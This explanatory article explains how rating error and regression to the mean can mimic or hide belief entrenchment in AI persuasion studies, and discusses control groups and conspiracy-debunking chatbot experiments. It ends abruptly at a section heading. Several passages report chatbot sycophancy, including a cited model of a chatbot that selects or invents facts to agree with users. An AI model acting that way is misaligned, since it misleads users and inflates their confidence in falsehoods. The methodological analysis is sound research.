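# Telling belief entrenchment from regression to the mean in studies of AI persuasion

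## Why a second belief rating moves when nobody has been persuaded

Entrenchment occurs when a person's belief moves further in the direction they already leaned. Regression to the mean is the tendency of people selected for a high or low first score to score closer to their group's average the second time, even if nothing has influenced them. Researchers studying AI persuasion have to distinguish the two because they usually look for entrenchment by measuring a belief twice, and two imperfect measurements of the same belief are enough to produce regression to the mean.

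In the usual study, a participant rates a claim from 0 to 100 (the prior rating), talks with a chatbot, and rates the same claim again (the post rating). Wardle, Brown and Scales note in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (2026) that comparing attitudes before and after is the most common method in published research on persuasion by large language models.

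Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, ran such a study with Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each participant described the theory in writing, and a language model condensed the description into one statement. Participants rated their statement before and after a conversation, on a slider from 0 (definitely false) through 50 (uncertain) to 100 (definitely true). In the second of two experiments, a chatbot that argued against the theory brought the average rating down from 80.5 to 65.9. Other participants, chosen at random, chatted about something unrelated, such as whether cats or dogs make better companions, and their ratings also fell, by 1.4 points on average. A fall this small may be partly chance, but rating error alone would be expected to produce a fall of this kind, and it can be much larger in other studies.

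Costello and colleagues set out to weaken beliefs, but much of the worry about chatbots is that they will strengthen them. Language models tend towards sycophancy, meaning that they agree with or validate the user regardless of the merits, and a user who hears mostly supporting arguments might become more convinced. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) asked 249 researchers to predict the result of an experiment in which people said which way they leaned on a decision, consulted a chatbot and then decided. Of the researchers, 82.3% expected the chatbot to drive people with opposite leanings further apart. The chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, yet it brought choices closer together by 0.22 standard deviations. The comparison was with people who stated a leaning in the same way and then decided without a chatbot, so error in the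 stated leanings affected both groups alike. A study with only before and after ratings has no such comparison group, so the same error can look like an effect of the chatbot.

### A rating is a belief plus an error

Someone who drags a slider to 80 might have stopped at 72 or 85 on another try. Mood, attention and whatever example happened to come to mind all affect the answer. The standard model of this is a sum:

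rating = underlying belief + rating error

The underlying belief is the average rating a person would give if asked many times under the same conditions. Rating error is the difference between one rating and that average. Revelle and Condon (2014), in *Reliability*, trace this model to Charles Spearman's 1904 work. Psychologists call the average a "true score", but Revelle and Condon warn that it isn't necessarily true, because it includes any systematic bias in the answers. If a participant always overstates a belief to annoy the researcher, the overstatement is part of the underlying belief as the model defines it.

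Because error is a deviation from the person's own average, it averages zero for people at every level of belief, and it has no correlation with belief across the group. The variance of the ratings (the square of their standard deviation, or SD) is therefore the variance of the underlying beliefs plus the variance of the errors. Reliability is the share that comes from the beliefs:

reliability = variance of underlying beliefs ÷ variance of ratings

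A reliability of 1 means ratings free of error, and a reliability of 0 means ratings that consist of nothing else.

The running example is an invented population whose underlying beliefs have a mean of 50 and an SD of 20 on the 0–100 scale. Each rating adds an independent error with an SD of 10, and both beliefs and errors follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. The variances are 400 and 100, so the ratings have a variance of 500 and an SD of about 22.4, and the reliability is 400 ÷ 500 = 0.8. (About 2.5% of ratings would fall outside the scale, which the example ignores.) In a real study, the researcher does not know these figures and has to estimate the reliability, which requires more than one rating per person.

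### The expected second rating

Suppose now that the chat has no effect at all. The second rating then contains the same underlying belief as the first and a fresh error. Since the two errors are unrelated to each other and to the belief, the only thing the two ratings share is the belief, and their covariance equals the variance of the underlying beliefs. The slope of the best straight line for predicting the second rating from the first is that covariance divided by the variance of the first rating. This ratio is the reliability. The line also passes through the point where both ratings are at the group's mean, which gives the formula for regression to the mean:

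expected post rating = group mean + reliability × (prior rating − group mean)

In the running example, people who first answer 80 will average 50 + 0.8 × 30 = 74 the second time, and people who first answer 20 will average 50 − 0.8 × 30 = 26. Individual second ratings vary widely around these averages, with an SD of about 13 among people who first answer 80.

An answer of 80 contains, on average, six points of upward error because moderate underlying beliefs are more common than extreme ones in this population. Someone with an underlying belief of 70 and an error of +10 answers 80, as does someone with an underlying belief of 90 and an error of −10. Upward and downward errors of the same size are equally likely, but there are about four and a half times as many people near 70 as near 90. Most people who answer 80 therefore have more moderate underlying beliefs and happened to err upward.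 Their next error will average zero, so their next rating will, on average, match their underlying belief.

The same arithmetic applies to everyone on one side of the scale. People who first answered above 50 average about 67.8 on the prior rating and about 64.3 on the post rating, a fall of 3.5 points even though nobody was persuaded. The review *Regression to the mean* (2005) points out that more measurement error makes the fall larger. At a reliability of 0.5, for example, people who first answered 80 would average 65 the second time.

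The calculation assumes that the second error is independent of the first. If a participant answers 80, remembers that answer ten minutes later, and repeats it to be consistent, the second rating contains the same error as the first. Ratings then regress less than the formula predicts.

### Selection produces the pattern

In the running example, the second set of ratings has a mean of 50 and an SD of 22.4, the same as the first. If regression to the mean were a pull towards the middle, the whole population's ratings would bunch together over time. About a fifth of the people who first answered above 50 answer below it the second time, and an equal number cross in the other direction. Other people who first answered near the middle have a large error in their second rating, and they replace those who moved away from the extremes.

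Senn (2011), in *Francis Galton and regression to the mean*, shows how easily a researcher can overlook those other people. He simulated the blood pressure of 1,000 people on two occasions with no treatment in between, and the average stayed near 90 mmHg. On the first occasion, 285 people had readings above the usual threshold for hypertension. A clinic would call back only these people, and their average fell by more than 2 mmHg. The apparent improvement came from leaving out the other 715, some of whom had risen past the threshold by the second occasion.

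The same pattern appears in real measurements. *Errors of Measurement* (Bland, 2017) describes a class in which two fellow students took the pulse of each of 185 students. The two sets of readings had nearly the same mean (72.6 and 73.3 beats per minute) and nearly the same spread. Yet students whose first reading was around 60 averaged 66.2 on the second, and students whose second reading was around 60 averaged 65 on the first. A change between the two readings could not explain why the pattern also appears when they are compared in reverse order.

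In 1886, Francis Galton, the Victorian scientist who named the pattern, reported in *Regression towards Mediocrity in Hereditary Stature* that adult children departed from the average height by only two-thirds as much as their parents did. He thought this was because remoter ancestors diluted the parents' contribution. But his own table also showed that the parents of an unusually tall or short person departed from the average by only a third as much as that person. His explanation can't account for this, because parents don't inherit height from their children.

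When nobody's belief changes, the running example gives the following averages:

| People picked out | Average prior rating | Average post rating |
|---|---|---|
| Prior rating of 80 | 80 | 74 |
| Prior rating of 20 | 20 | 26 |
| Prior rating above 50 | 67.8 | 64.3 |
| Prior rating below 50 | 32.2 | 35.7 |
| Post rating of 80 | 74 | 80 |
| Post rating above 50 | 64.3 | 67.8 |
| Everyone | 50 | 50 |

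Sources disagree about how much the phrase "regression to the mean" explains. The essay *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* presents it as a universal feature of paired measures that do not correlate perfectly, and warns scientists against inventing causes for it. A commentary on the essay, *Scientific Misunderstanding*, replies that saying scores changed "because of regression" means only that they changed. The commentary is right about the wording. "Regression" is the name for the average's fall from 80 to 74, which happens because the first rating contains six points of error that the second does not repeat.

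The commentary makes another point that matters more for belief studies, which is that the direction a person's score should move depends on which group's mean one uses. The formula uses the group's mean, not the midpoint of the scale. Both are 50 in the running example, but they will differ among people recruited because they believe something. Costello and colleagues' participants averaged about 81 before the chat. Suppose such a sample comes from a population that averages 75, and the ratings have a reliability of 0.8. Someone who first answers 60 leans towards believing the claim, and error alone moves their expected second answer to 63, further in the direction they already leaned.

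### Moderation or hardening, depending on how one sorts

When the group's mean lies near the midpoint and the researcher sorts people by their prior rating, measurement error looks like moderation and can hide real entrenchment. If a chat in the running example moves every underlying belief 10% further from 50, so that 70 becomes 72 and 30 becomes 28, the average rating among people who first answered above 50 still falls from 67.8 to 65.7. A researcher who looks only at those two averages will report that the chatbot moderated their beliefs. The chat would have to push beliefs 25% further from 50 before the average stopped falling.

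Sorting by the prior rating can also make error look like successful persuasion, if the direction of the persuasion depends on that rating. Yu and Chen (2015), in *The need to control for regression to the mean in social psychology*, showed this with an experiment that involved no influence. Thirteen students rated 280 faces for attractiveness and rated them again half an hour later. In between, the researchers told them that a black box on the screen hid a group rating. The computer had set each hidden rating at, above or below the student's own, and faces with high first ratings were more likely to get a lower group rating. In the standard analysis, students appeared to have moved towards group ratings they had never seen. Once Yu and Chen added the first rating to the regression, the coefficient for the group rating fell from 0.082 to 0.005, which was indistinguishable from zero.

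In *Assessing and correcting for regression toward the mean in deviance-induced social conformity*, a control group moved towards group judgments it had not seen. People who had seen the judgments moved more, so conformity was not only an artefact of regression to the mean.

Some chatbot experiments have the same structure. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, had 53 people rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale. The chatbot argued for leniency if a rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. Average ratings went from 7.49 to 7.10 in the lenient condition and from 3.19 to 4.44 in the strict condition. Regression to the mean would also shift ratings in these directions. The average for acts discussed with a neutral chatbot stayed at 5.40 and was 5.37 two weeks later. This doesn't rule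 out regression, because an average over high and low ratings together can stay level while the high ones drift down and the low ones drift up. The useful comparison is with neutral-chat ratings that began on the same side of 5. Teng and colleagues do report that supplementary analyses excluded regression to the mean as the explanation.

Sorting people by something that comes after the first rating is enough to make error look like entrenchment. The simplest case is sorting by the post rating itself. In the running example, users who ended above 50 rose from 64.3 to 67.8 on average, and those who ended at 80 appear to have hardened by six points.

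Sorting by a later choice is harder to spot. For half a century, psychologists had people rate a set of items, choose between two they had rated alike, and then rate everything again. The chosen item usually went up and the rejected one down, which seemed to show that choosing had strengthened the preference. *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* (Izuma and Murayama, 2013) reviews a critique by Chen and Risen, who pointed out that the choice also gives information about what the person preferred all along. Izuma and Murayama simulated the procedure 10,000 times with preferences that never changed, and the ratings of the chosen and rejected items still spread apart.

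An AI study could repeat the mistake by asking users after the chat whether they would share an article supporting the claim, then comparing those who would with those who would not. In the running example, people whose prior rating was exactly 50 still differ in their underlying beliefs, with an SD of about 9. If those with beliefs above 50 say yes and those below say no, the first group will average 57 on the post rating and the second 43. On a graph, the two groups would appear to start at the same point and become entrenched in opposite directions, though nobody's belief had changed. The gap shrinks when choices depend less on belief, as Izuma and Murayama found when they added noise to the simulated choices, but its direction stays the same as long as belief has some influence on the choice.

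## Deciding which kind of entrenchment is being claimed

Papers on chatbots use the word "entrenchment" for several different things. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) calls a belief entrenched when it has become harder to change with contradictory evidence. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) uses the word for a systematic tendency to update towards one's existing leaning, whatever the evidence. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), 336 people talked with chatbots prompted to persuade them, and the word describes how people with extreme views may dig in when the chatbot disagrees. A user can fit one of these descriptions without fitting the others. For example, someone who goes from 70 to 80 after reading a good argument has moved further in the direction they leaned, but may be ready to move back.

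Rating error distorts these claims in different ways, so a researcher has to identify which one is being made before choosing an analysis. Each contrast below compares an AI arm with a control arm, whose participants are randomly assigned to give both ratings without the AI influence under study.

| Claim | Quantity to estimate | What rating error does to a simple before/after comparison |
|---|---|---|
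| The group's average moves towards its initial side | Average post rating, AI arm minus control arm, counted as positive towards that side | Nothing on average if everyone stays in; looks like moderation if the study recruited people for strong ratings |
| Ratings become more extreme | Average distance of post ratings from 50, AI arm minus control arm | Nothing if error is equal both times; looks like hardening if the second rating is noisier |
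| People move further along their own lean | The same distance, counted as negative for anyone who ends on the opposite side from their prior rating | Looks like moderation |
| People become more certain without changing position | Average certainty, AI arm minus control arm, reported beside the effect on position | Nothing on average across the whole sample; people picked for high certainty appear to lose some |
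| People resist counter-evidence | Shift caused by a counter-message after the control activity, minus the shift it causes after the AI chat | Looks like weak resistance if the study picked people for strong ratings |
| Updates are predictable from the prior | Slope of change on prior rating, AI arm minus control arm | Pushes the slope below zero, which looks like moderation |
| Some individuals harden | Share of people whose underlying belief the AI moves further along their lean; the gap between arms in hardened ratings is only a rough guide | Creates hardeners from nothing: about 40% of people in the running example |

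Claims about a group's average are common in research on deliberation. *Deliberative Distortions* looked for polarization in 2,601 group-issue pairs from 21 Deliberative Polls (events at which members of the public discuss policy) and found faint moderation instead. It suggests that outside forces had pushed attitudes slightly apart beforehand. Rating error may also have contributed to this moderation, if the analysis scored groups by the side they began on. Averaging doesn't remove the problem, because in groups of 15 drawn at random from the running example, it shrinks the error and the real differences between groups by the same factor, so the reliability of a group's average is still 0.8.

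### Folded and signed extremity

Extremity is a rating's distance from the scale's midpoint, which is 50 on a 0–100 scale. Folded scoring ignores which side of the midpoint the rating is on, so 30 and 70 both score 20. Signed scoring gives a rating a negative score if it is on the opposite side from where the person started. Someone who moves from 70 to 80 scores 30 on the second rating, and someone who moves from 70 to 40 scores −10.

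In a normal distribution, the average distance from the mean is the SD multiplied by √(2/π), or about 0.798. The ratings in the running example have a mean of 50 and an SD of 22.4, which gives

average folded extremity = 0.798 × 22.4 ≈ 17.8

The second set of ratings has the same mean and SD, so its average distance from 50 is also 17.8. Error inflates this figure (underlying beliefs are only 16.0 points from 50 on average), but it inflates both measurements equally.

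Signed scoring also starts at 17.8, since everyone begins on their own side. For the second rating, however, the formula for regression to the mean applies. A person who first answered *d* points from 50 will on average answer 0.8 × *d* points from 50 on the same side, and therefore

average signed extremity of the post rating = 0.8 × 17.8 ≈ 14.3

This is the same 3.5-point fall as among people who first answered above 50. It comes entirely from the fifth of people who cross the midpoint, who end up 8.7 points beyond it on average. Folded scoring counts that distance as +8.7 and signed scoring counts it as −8.7, so the two methods differ by 17.4 points for a fifth of the sample.

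Folded scoring depends on the error staying the same size in both ratings. Suppose a chat leaves every underlying belief unchanged but makes the second answer more erratic, with an error SD of 15 instead of 10. Average folded extremity then rises to 19.9. A control arm can't correct this if the AI conversation made the answers more erratic. The signed average would stay at 14.3, because extra error in the second rating is as likely to go one way as the other, at least away from the ends of the scale.

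When error is equal and the study has a control arm, either score detects real entrenchment. If the chat moves every underlying belief 10% further from 50, folded extremity averages 19.3 in the AI arm and 17.8 in the control arm. Signed extremity averages 15.7 and 14.3 in the same arms. Both differences are about 1.4 points, slightly less than the true increase of 1.6.

The two scores differ when people change sides. A user who goes from 60 to 10 has become far more extreme, but the chat hasn't entrenched their original view. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) reports that ratings in a fact-checking task clustered more strongly at the ends of the scale after participants saw an AI's response, and that in 21.0% of cases participants reversed their stance to match an AI that had disagreed with them. A folded score would mix those reversals with cases in which the AI reinforced a participant's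 existing view.

Signed scoring still requires choosing whether to weight each person or each camp equally. If 80 people at 60 and 20 people at 10 move to 65 and 20 after a chat, people move an average of 2 points further in the direction they already leaned, but the gap between the two camps shrinks from 50 points to 45. Conlon and Schwardmann use the gap. Relative to people who had no chat, those leaning up chose 0.113 standard deviations lower and those leaning down chose 0.103 higher, so the gap was 0.22 narrower. They point out that when leanings are lopsided, the gap can widen while the population as a whole becomes less polarized, or the reverse.

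### Certainty needs its own question

Extremity expresses a kind of confidence on a scale from "definitely false" to "definitely true", but not on a scale of support for a policy. A person who answers 60 on a policy scale may be quite sure that mild support is right, and two people who both answer 90 may differ in how firmly they hold the view. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* therefore reports extremity and certainty as separate outcomes.

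In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) measured position and certainty separately. Their 557 participants had to discover the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. In each of three rounds, participants wrote down their current rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be correct. Between rounds, a chatbot gave them a new sequence. A participant could keep the same rule throughout and become more certain of it.

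People can become more certain while moving away from their initial lean. After each decision, Conlon and Schwardmann asked participants how certain they were that their choice was within a small margin of the best one for them. The standard chatbot raised this certainty by 0.14 standard deviations in tasks with a correct answer and by 0.12 in tasks without one, though it had drawn choices towards the middle. They also asked how sure participants were that the best choice lay on a particular side of a threshold. On that question, people with opposite leanings did not move apart; the estimate was −0.05 standard deviations and not statistically significant. Researchers who asked only the first question might have reported entrenchment.

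Certainty has at least two parts. *Values and attitude certainty* (2022) distinguishes clarity, the sense of knowing what one's attitude is, from correctness, the sense that the attitude is right. In the experiments in *Unpacking attitude certainty*, repeatedly expressing an attitude affected clarity, and feedback about consensus affected correctness. Rating a belief twice is a form of repeated expression, so clarity may rise even if the chatbot has no effect. An agreeable chatbot seems more likely to affect the sense of correctness, but a single question about how "certain" people feel will not separate that from clarity.

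A certainty question also has its own rating error, and the reliability of the belief rating is a poor guide to it. If certainty averages 60 and its reliability is 0.6, people who first report 90 will average 78 the second time, a drop of 12 points. With a reliability of 0.8, the drop would be 6 points. The errors in the two answers may also be related, since someone in an emphatic mood can push both sliders too far. In that case, a rise in extremity and a rise in certainty are not independent evidence.

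### Resistance, and asking people whether they changed

There is some support for treating certainty as a measure of resistance, but greater certainty may not always mean greater resistance. In *What Doesn't Kill Me Makes Me Stronger*, people who resisted an attack on their attitude became more certain of it, provided they believed the attack was strong, and the added certainty had implications for how they resisted later attacks. But *A new look at the consequences of attitude certainty* (2008), which compared one-sided attitudes with ambivalent ones, argues that certainty amplifies whatever effect an attitude already tends to have, so it does not always strengthen the attitude.

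To test resistance directly, researchers have to present an argument against the belief after the chat. They randomly assign people to the AI chat or the control activity, then randomly give half of each group the argument. If it lowers the average rating by 8 points after the control activity and by 5 after the AI chat, the chat has added 3 points of resistance. A study without the later argument could find no change in ratings during the chat and miss the added resistance.

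Asking participants whether a conversation strengthened their view avoids the need for two ratings, but the answers are hard to trust. Graham and Coppock (2021), in *Asking About Attitude Change*, show that people asked how their attitude changed often report its level instead. In Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993), participants who read essays on capital punishment reported that their attitudes had polarized, and those with extreme attitudes generally reported more polarization, but ratings taken before and after showed none. Graham and Coppock's finding would explain this discrepancy. The before/after ratings don't settle the question either, because rating error would make polarization harder to detect if the analysis scored people by their initial side.

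### Ceilings and floors

Someone who starts at 95 can rise by only 5 points but fall by 95. Suppose their conviction would put them at 95 on a scale with no upper end, with the usual error SD of 10. If answers above 100 are recorded as 100, their recorded answers average 93. A chat that raises their conviction by 20 points then raises the recorded average by only 6.7, while one that lowers it by 20 points lowers the average by 18. If half of a group of such people hardened by 20 points and the other half softened by 20, the group's recorded average would fall by 5.7 points. The reverse happens at 0.

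A control arm doesn't recover the points lost to the ceiling, because the ceiling limits the increase in the AI arm itself. Epstein (2025) criticises most models of repeated survey answers for assuming that answers can move equally far up and down from every point of the scale, and for treating the scale's limits as a nuisance to correct afterwards. The problem is acute in studies that recruit believers. On a scale that ends at 100, a sample that averages 80 before the chat can't rise by more than 20 points on average, however effective the chatbot is.

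Extra noise also biases signed scores near the end of a scale, because answers have more room to move inwards than outwards. Conlon and Schwardmann considered whether this explained their result. They found some sign of it in the three tasks that offered only two options, where a person who already favours one option can't choose it any more strongly. When they replaced those choices with ratings of certainty, the estimated narrowing fell from 0.21 to 0.13 standard deviations. In most of the other tasks, the control group's choices were far from the limits, and the narrowing was not significantly related to that distance.

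### When a stronger belief is justified

Suppose a user thinks a claim is 70% likely to be true and consults a source that gives the right answer 80% of the time. By the user's own estimate, the source has a 62% chance of supporting the claim and a 38% chance of opposing it. Under Bayes' rule (the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence), support raises the belief to about 90%, and opposition lowers it to about 37%. The user will probably end up more convinced, without making any error in reasoning. The probability-weighted average of the two possible later beliefs is still 70%. Average signed extremity, which counts beliefs below 50% as negative, therefore stays at 20 points, while average folded extremity, which ignores the sign, rises from 20 to 30.

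Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, prove more generally that a Bayesian who learns something must on average become more certain. One would therefore expect a useful chatbot to increase folded extremity or certainty. But in the standard model, a Bayesian cannot expect their own belief to move in a particular direction. The other use of "entrenchment", to mean irrational updating, is based on this constraint. He et al., who studied the beliefs that language models express, look for updates that are predictable from the prior across many questions (the Martingale Score), because a justified update is hard to tell from a biased one in a single case.

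People can rationally move in opposite directions even after seeing the same evidence. In an experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read one study suggesting that it deters crime and one suggesting that it doesn't, and both groups became more convinced of their views. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, show that careful reasoners could have done the same if they assumed that researchers tend to find what they already believe and that most experts disagreed with them. A supporter would then expect a study to find no deterrence whatever the truth, and so would learn more from the study that did find it. The same reasoning would lead an opponent to learn more from the study that found no deterrence.

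Dorst objects in *Rational Polarization* that such models don't cover cases where people can foresee their own drift, and argues that this drift can also be rational when evidence is ambiguous. For example, someone who looks for a word that fits a pattern of letters becomes certain that one exists if they find it, but if they don't, they may have overlooked it and should stay near 50%. Their average confidence will therefore predictably rise over many such puzzles. If Dorst is right, predictable updating is a reason to suspect irrationality but does not prove it.

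Entrenchment may also come from the evidence a user receives. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models a chatbot that selects or invents facts to support whatever the user has just said. A user who doesn't know this can update correctly and still grow confident in a falsehood. In Batista and Griffiths's task, the rule was "three even numbers", but a participant who guessed "increases by 2" might receive 8-10-12, which fits both rules. With an unmodified chatbot, 5.9% of participants found the rule, compared with 29.5% of those who received random even-number sequences. Yet the unmodified chatbot inflated participants' confidence about as much as one prompted to confirm their guesses.

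Conlon and Schwardmann's participants also became more certain, but in tasks with a correct answer their errors shrank by 0.12 standard deviations, so at least some of the added certainty was justified. Both experiments could distinguish justified from unjustified certainty because the researchers knew the right answers. A political or moral question may have no agreed answer to check against. With random assignment, researchers can still establish that a chatbot moved people further in the direction they already leaned, which matters to anyone worried about polarization, but calling the movement irrational requires a further argument about what the evidence warranted.

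## Choosing a control group and deciding whom to include

Random assignment gives the control arm, on average, the same rating error as the AI arm, so subtracting one arm's change from the other's removes regression to the mean. Suppose a researcher randomly assigns half of the people in the running example who first answer above 50 to a chat with an AI, and the chat lowers every underlying belief by 10 points. The control arm's average rating falls from 67.8 to 64.3 through regression alone, while the AI arm's falls from 67.8 to 54.3. The AI arm's 13.5-point fall overstates the effect of the chat, but the 10-point difference between the final ratings matches it. If the chat had instead raised every belief by 3.5 points, the AI arm's average would have ended where it started, and the researcher could have detected the entrenchment only by comparing it with the control arm's.

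Subtracting the control arm's change from the AI arm's works only if measurement error would move both arms equally, so participants in both have to meet the same entry rule. If the AI arm contains only people who answered above 50 and the control arm contains everyone, the control average won't fall, and the researcher will mistake 3.5 points of regression for an effect of the AI. Both arms also have to wait equally long before the second rating. If control participants give their second rating immediately, memory may make the errors in their two ratings correlate at, say, 0.5. Their average then falls by 1.8 points instead of 3.5, and the other half of the regression looks like an effect of the chat.

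### The 2024 conspiracy experiments

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) used this design with 2,190 American conspiracy believers. As in *Just the Facts*, participants rated a one-sentence summary of their own theory before and after a chat. The analysis included only people who rated their theory 50 or above before the chat. A random 60% had a three-round conversation in which the language model GPT-4 Turbo argued against the theory. The other 40% had a conversation of the same form about the American medical system, firefighters, or whether cats or dogs are better.

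In the first experiment, belief fell by 21.43% in the AI arm and by 1.04% in the control arm. In the second, it fell by 19.41% in the AI arm and 2.94% in the control arm. After adjusting for each person's prior rating, the arms differed by 16.8 points in the first experiment and 12.3 in the second.

These are the figures as first published. *Science* has since published Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, which explains that the screening criteria were applied inconsistently in the manuscript and the analysis code, and that a code-merging error added extraneous rows to the public dataset. The researchers report that their corrected results match the originals in direction, statistical significance and substantive size. The corrected dataset that Costello, Pennycook and Rand released in September 2026 has 748 screened participants in the first experiment and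 1,346 in the second, and 2,044 people across the two gave both ratings. A screening mistake that treats both arms alike changes which people the result describes, but it doesn't bias the comparison between the arms. In a study with only before and after ratings, the same mistake can bias the estimated effect because there is no control group.

### Why the control ratings barely fell

The control groups started at averages of 84.1 and 81.5, so they fell by roughly 0.9 and 2.4 points. In the running example, people with those starting averages would fall by 6.8 and 6.3 points. About a fifth of the people who start above 50 in the example would also answer below 50 the second time, but only 2.4% of the controls in the first experiment did.

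The main reason is probably that ratings regress towards the mean of the group they came from, and this group's mean was well above 50 because participants had named a theory they already found credible. Choosing people by what they write doesn't select for upward error in a rating they haven't given yet. Only the threshold at 50 selected for that error, and it removed few people. By the original counts, it removed 56 and left 774 in the first experiment, and removed 209 and left 1,553 in the second. If the people removed had averaged 25, everyone who gave a rating would have averaged about 80 in the first experiment and 74 in the second. At a reliability of 0.8, the controls should then fall by about 0.8 and 1.3 points, much closer to what happened.

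Another comparison in the first experiment supports this explanation. Participants also rated 15 well-known conspiracy theories before and after the chat. The control arm's ratings rose by 1.64 points across the whole list but fell by 3.32 points across the theories that a participant had first rated above the midpoint. The people and the chats were the same, but the second analysis included only ratings that were high at first, and some of those were high because of error.

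The controls' ratings may have stayed stable partly because people remembered their first answers, since the conversations lasted only 8.4 minutes on average. The scale's upper limit may also have helped, because someone whose conviction would put them well above 100 will answer 100 both times. The published averages can't distinguish between these explanations.

A small fall in one study's control arm is also a poor reason to omit the control arm from the next study. Costello and colleagues ran a supplementary study with 101 people from Lucid, a supplier of less attentive respondents, and gave all of them the debunking chat. Belief fell by 11.0 points from an average of 87.8, and the article presents this as a replication. But only 211 of the 901 people who entered had passed the attention checks. If those 211 still gave noisier ratings than participants in the main experiments, their ratings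 would have regressed further, and the study had no control arm to measure by how much.

### What the control participants should do

The control activity determines what the difference between the arms measures. For each activity, the table lists what contributes to that difference besides the AI's arguments.

| Control activity | What else the difference between arms contains |
|---|---|
| Repeated rating only | Time, tiredness, contact with a chatbot, thinking about the topic, and hints about the answer the researcher wants |
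| Unrelated AI chat | Thinking about the topic, and hints about the wanted answer |
| Static text on the topic | The difference between reading and conversing, minus anything the text itself achieves |
| Bare statement that the belief is wrong | Thinking about the topic at length |
| Neutral AI chat on the same topic | Hints about the wanted answer, minus any effect of the "neutral" chat |

The cheapest option is to have the control group rate the belief again. In *Correcting campaign misinformation* (2024), a study of fact-checks without AI, the control group simply rated again how believable the claim was. Giving the control group an unrelated chat fills the time in the same way as the AI arm's conversation. In the 2024 conspiracy experiments, the chatbot argued with some control participants about pets but only asked others about their experiences of doctors or firefighters. Results did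 not differ significantly between the three topics, so there is no sign that arguing with a chatbot about any topic at all weakens a conspiracy belief.

Using a static text as the control tests only whether talking with the AI changes belief more than reading the text does. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* studied 789 American adults in the days after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump. Some discussed their theory about it with an AI, while the controls either chatted about something irrelevant or read a fact sheet. Belief ended 0.38 standard deviations lower in the AI group than among the controls. That difference is hard to interpret because the comparison combines both kinds of control, and a fact sheet may change minds too.

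*Just the Facts*, the 2026 follow-up to the 2024 experiments, shows how much the choice of control group can matter. Costello and colleagues gave one group a single AI-written message about their theory instead of a conversation. Belief fell by 11.8 points after the message and 14.6 after the dialogue. The dialogue's estimated effect is 13.1 points compared with an unrelated chat but only 2.8 compared with the message, and the interval around the smaller figure includes zero. A researcher who used only the message as a control might conclude that talking to an AI has little effect on belief.

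#### Answering as the researcher wants

After hearing an AI argue for ten minutes that a theory is false, participants can more easily guess which answer the researcher hopes for than if they had talked about cats. Psychologists call the resulting change in answers a demand effect. Random assignment doesn't remove it, because the hint comes from the treatment itself.

Telling a control group simply that its belief is wrong gives participants much of the hint about what the researchers want, without the arguments. In an experiment on antisemitic conspiracy theories, the ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, used two comparison groups. One discussed working from home with the AI, and the other was told only that their belief had been identified as a dangerous conspiracy. Hopkins, Costello, Pennycook and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, did much the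 same with 1,802 Republicans who endorsed claims of election fraud. Their AI dialogues reduced confidence in the claims compared with both an unrelated dialogue and a simple statement that the claim was incorrect. This result is hard to explain if participants were only complying with the researchers' apparent wishes.

*Just the Facts* gives a rough upper limit on the demand effect. In one arm, Costello and colleagues told the AI to talk people out of their theory without using evidence or reasoning, and belief fell by 3.8 points, against 10.9 with the ordinary dialogue. Those 3.8 points include regression to the mean, any demand effect and whatever the rhetoric achieved. If demand was equally strong in both arms, it can account for at most about a third of the ordinary dialogue's effect. But it may have been stronger in the ordinary dialogue, since people may find it easier to give way politely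 to a good argument than to a bad one. In another arm, they told participants beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, and belief fell by 9.1 points. This did not differ detectably from the ordinary dialogue, though the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points or more.

For studies of sycophancy, a neutral chatbot that discusses the same topic is an attractive control, because merely talking about a belief might strengthen it. The researcher has to check that this chatbot is neutral. Conlon and Schwardmann's standard chatbot gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, so a control group that used it would be exposed to some of the influence under study. Adding a second control group that chats about an unrelated topic would show whether the "neutral" chatbot changed anyone's beliefs.

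### Ratings from a public website

Costello, Pennycook and Rand also put their debunking chat on a public website, DebunkBot. Users talk with the AI about their own theory, and the site does not randomly assign anyone to a control chat. In *Debunkbot Analysis*, Dollman (2025) reports that 61% of users became less certain of their theory, 17% became more certain and 23% gave the same rating twice.

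Rating error could account for all of the 17% of users whose ratings rose, so that figure doesn't show that the chat entrenched anyone. In the running example, the error in the difference between two ratings has an SD of about 14 points. Even if the chat lowered every underlying belief by 13.5 points, 17% of people would still give a higher second rating. Similarly, some of the 61% whose ratings fell would have given a lower second rating without the chat. But in a group that nobody selected by rating, error alone should produce about as many rises as falls, so the lopsided split is some evidence that the chat lowered beliefs. It gives no reliable estimate of how many people the chat persuaded.

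Other features of the site could have biased the split. The slider starts at 50, as Dollman points out, so someone who clicks past both questions appears to be 50% certain both times. A believer who answers 90 and then clicks past only the second question appears to have dropped 40 points. A control arm would contain the same careless clicks. Most visitors left before finishing, and those who stayed were an unusual group, with more reporting a doctorate than only a high school diploma. The landing page also invites people to test their beliefs against an AI, which Dollman thinks may make keeping one's view feel like winning. Such a demand effect would make people appear more stubborn.

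### Two arms that both persuade

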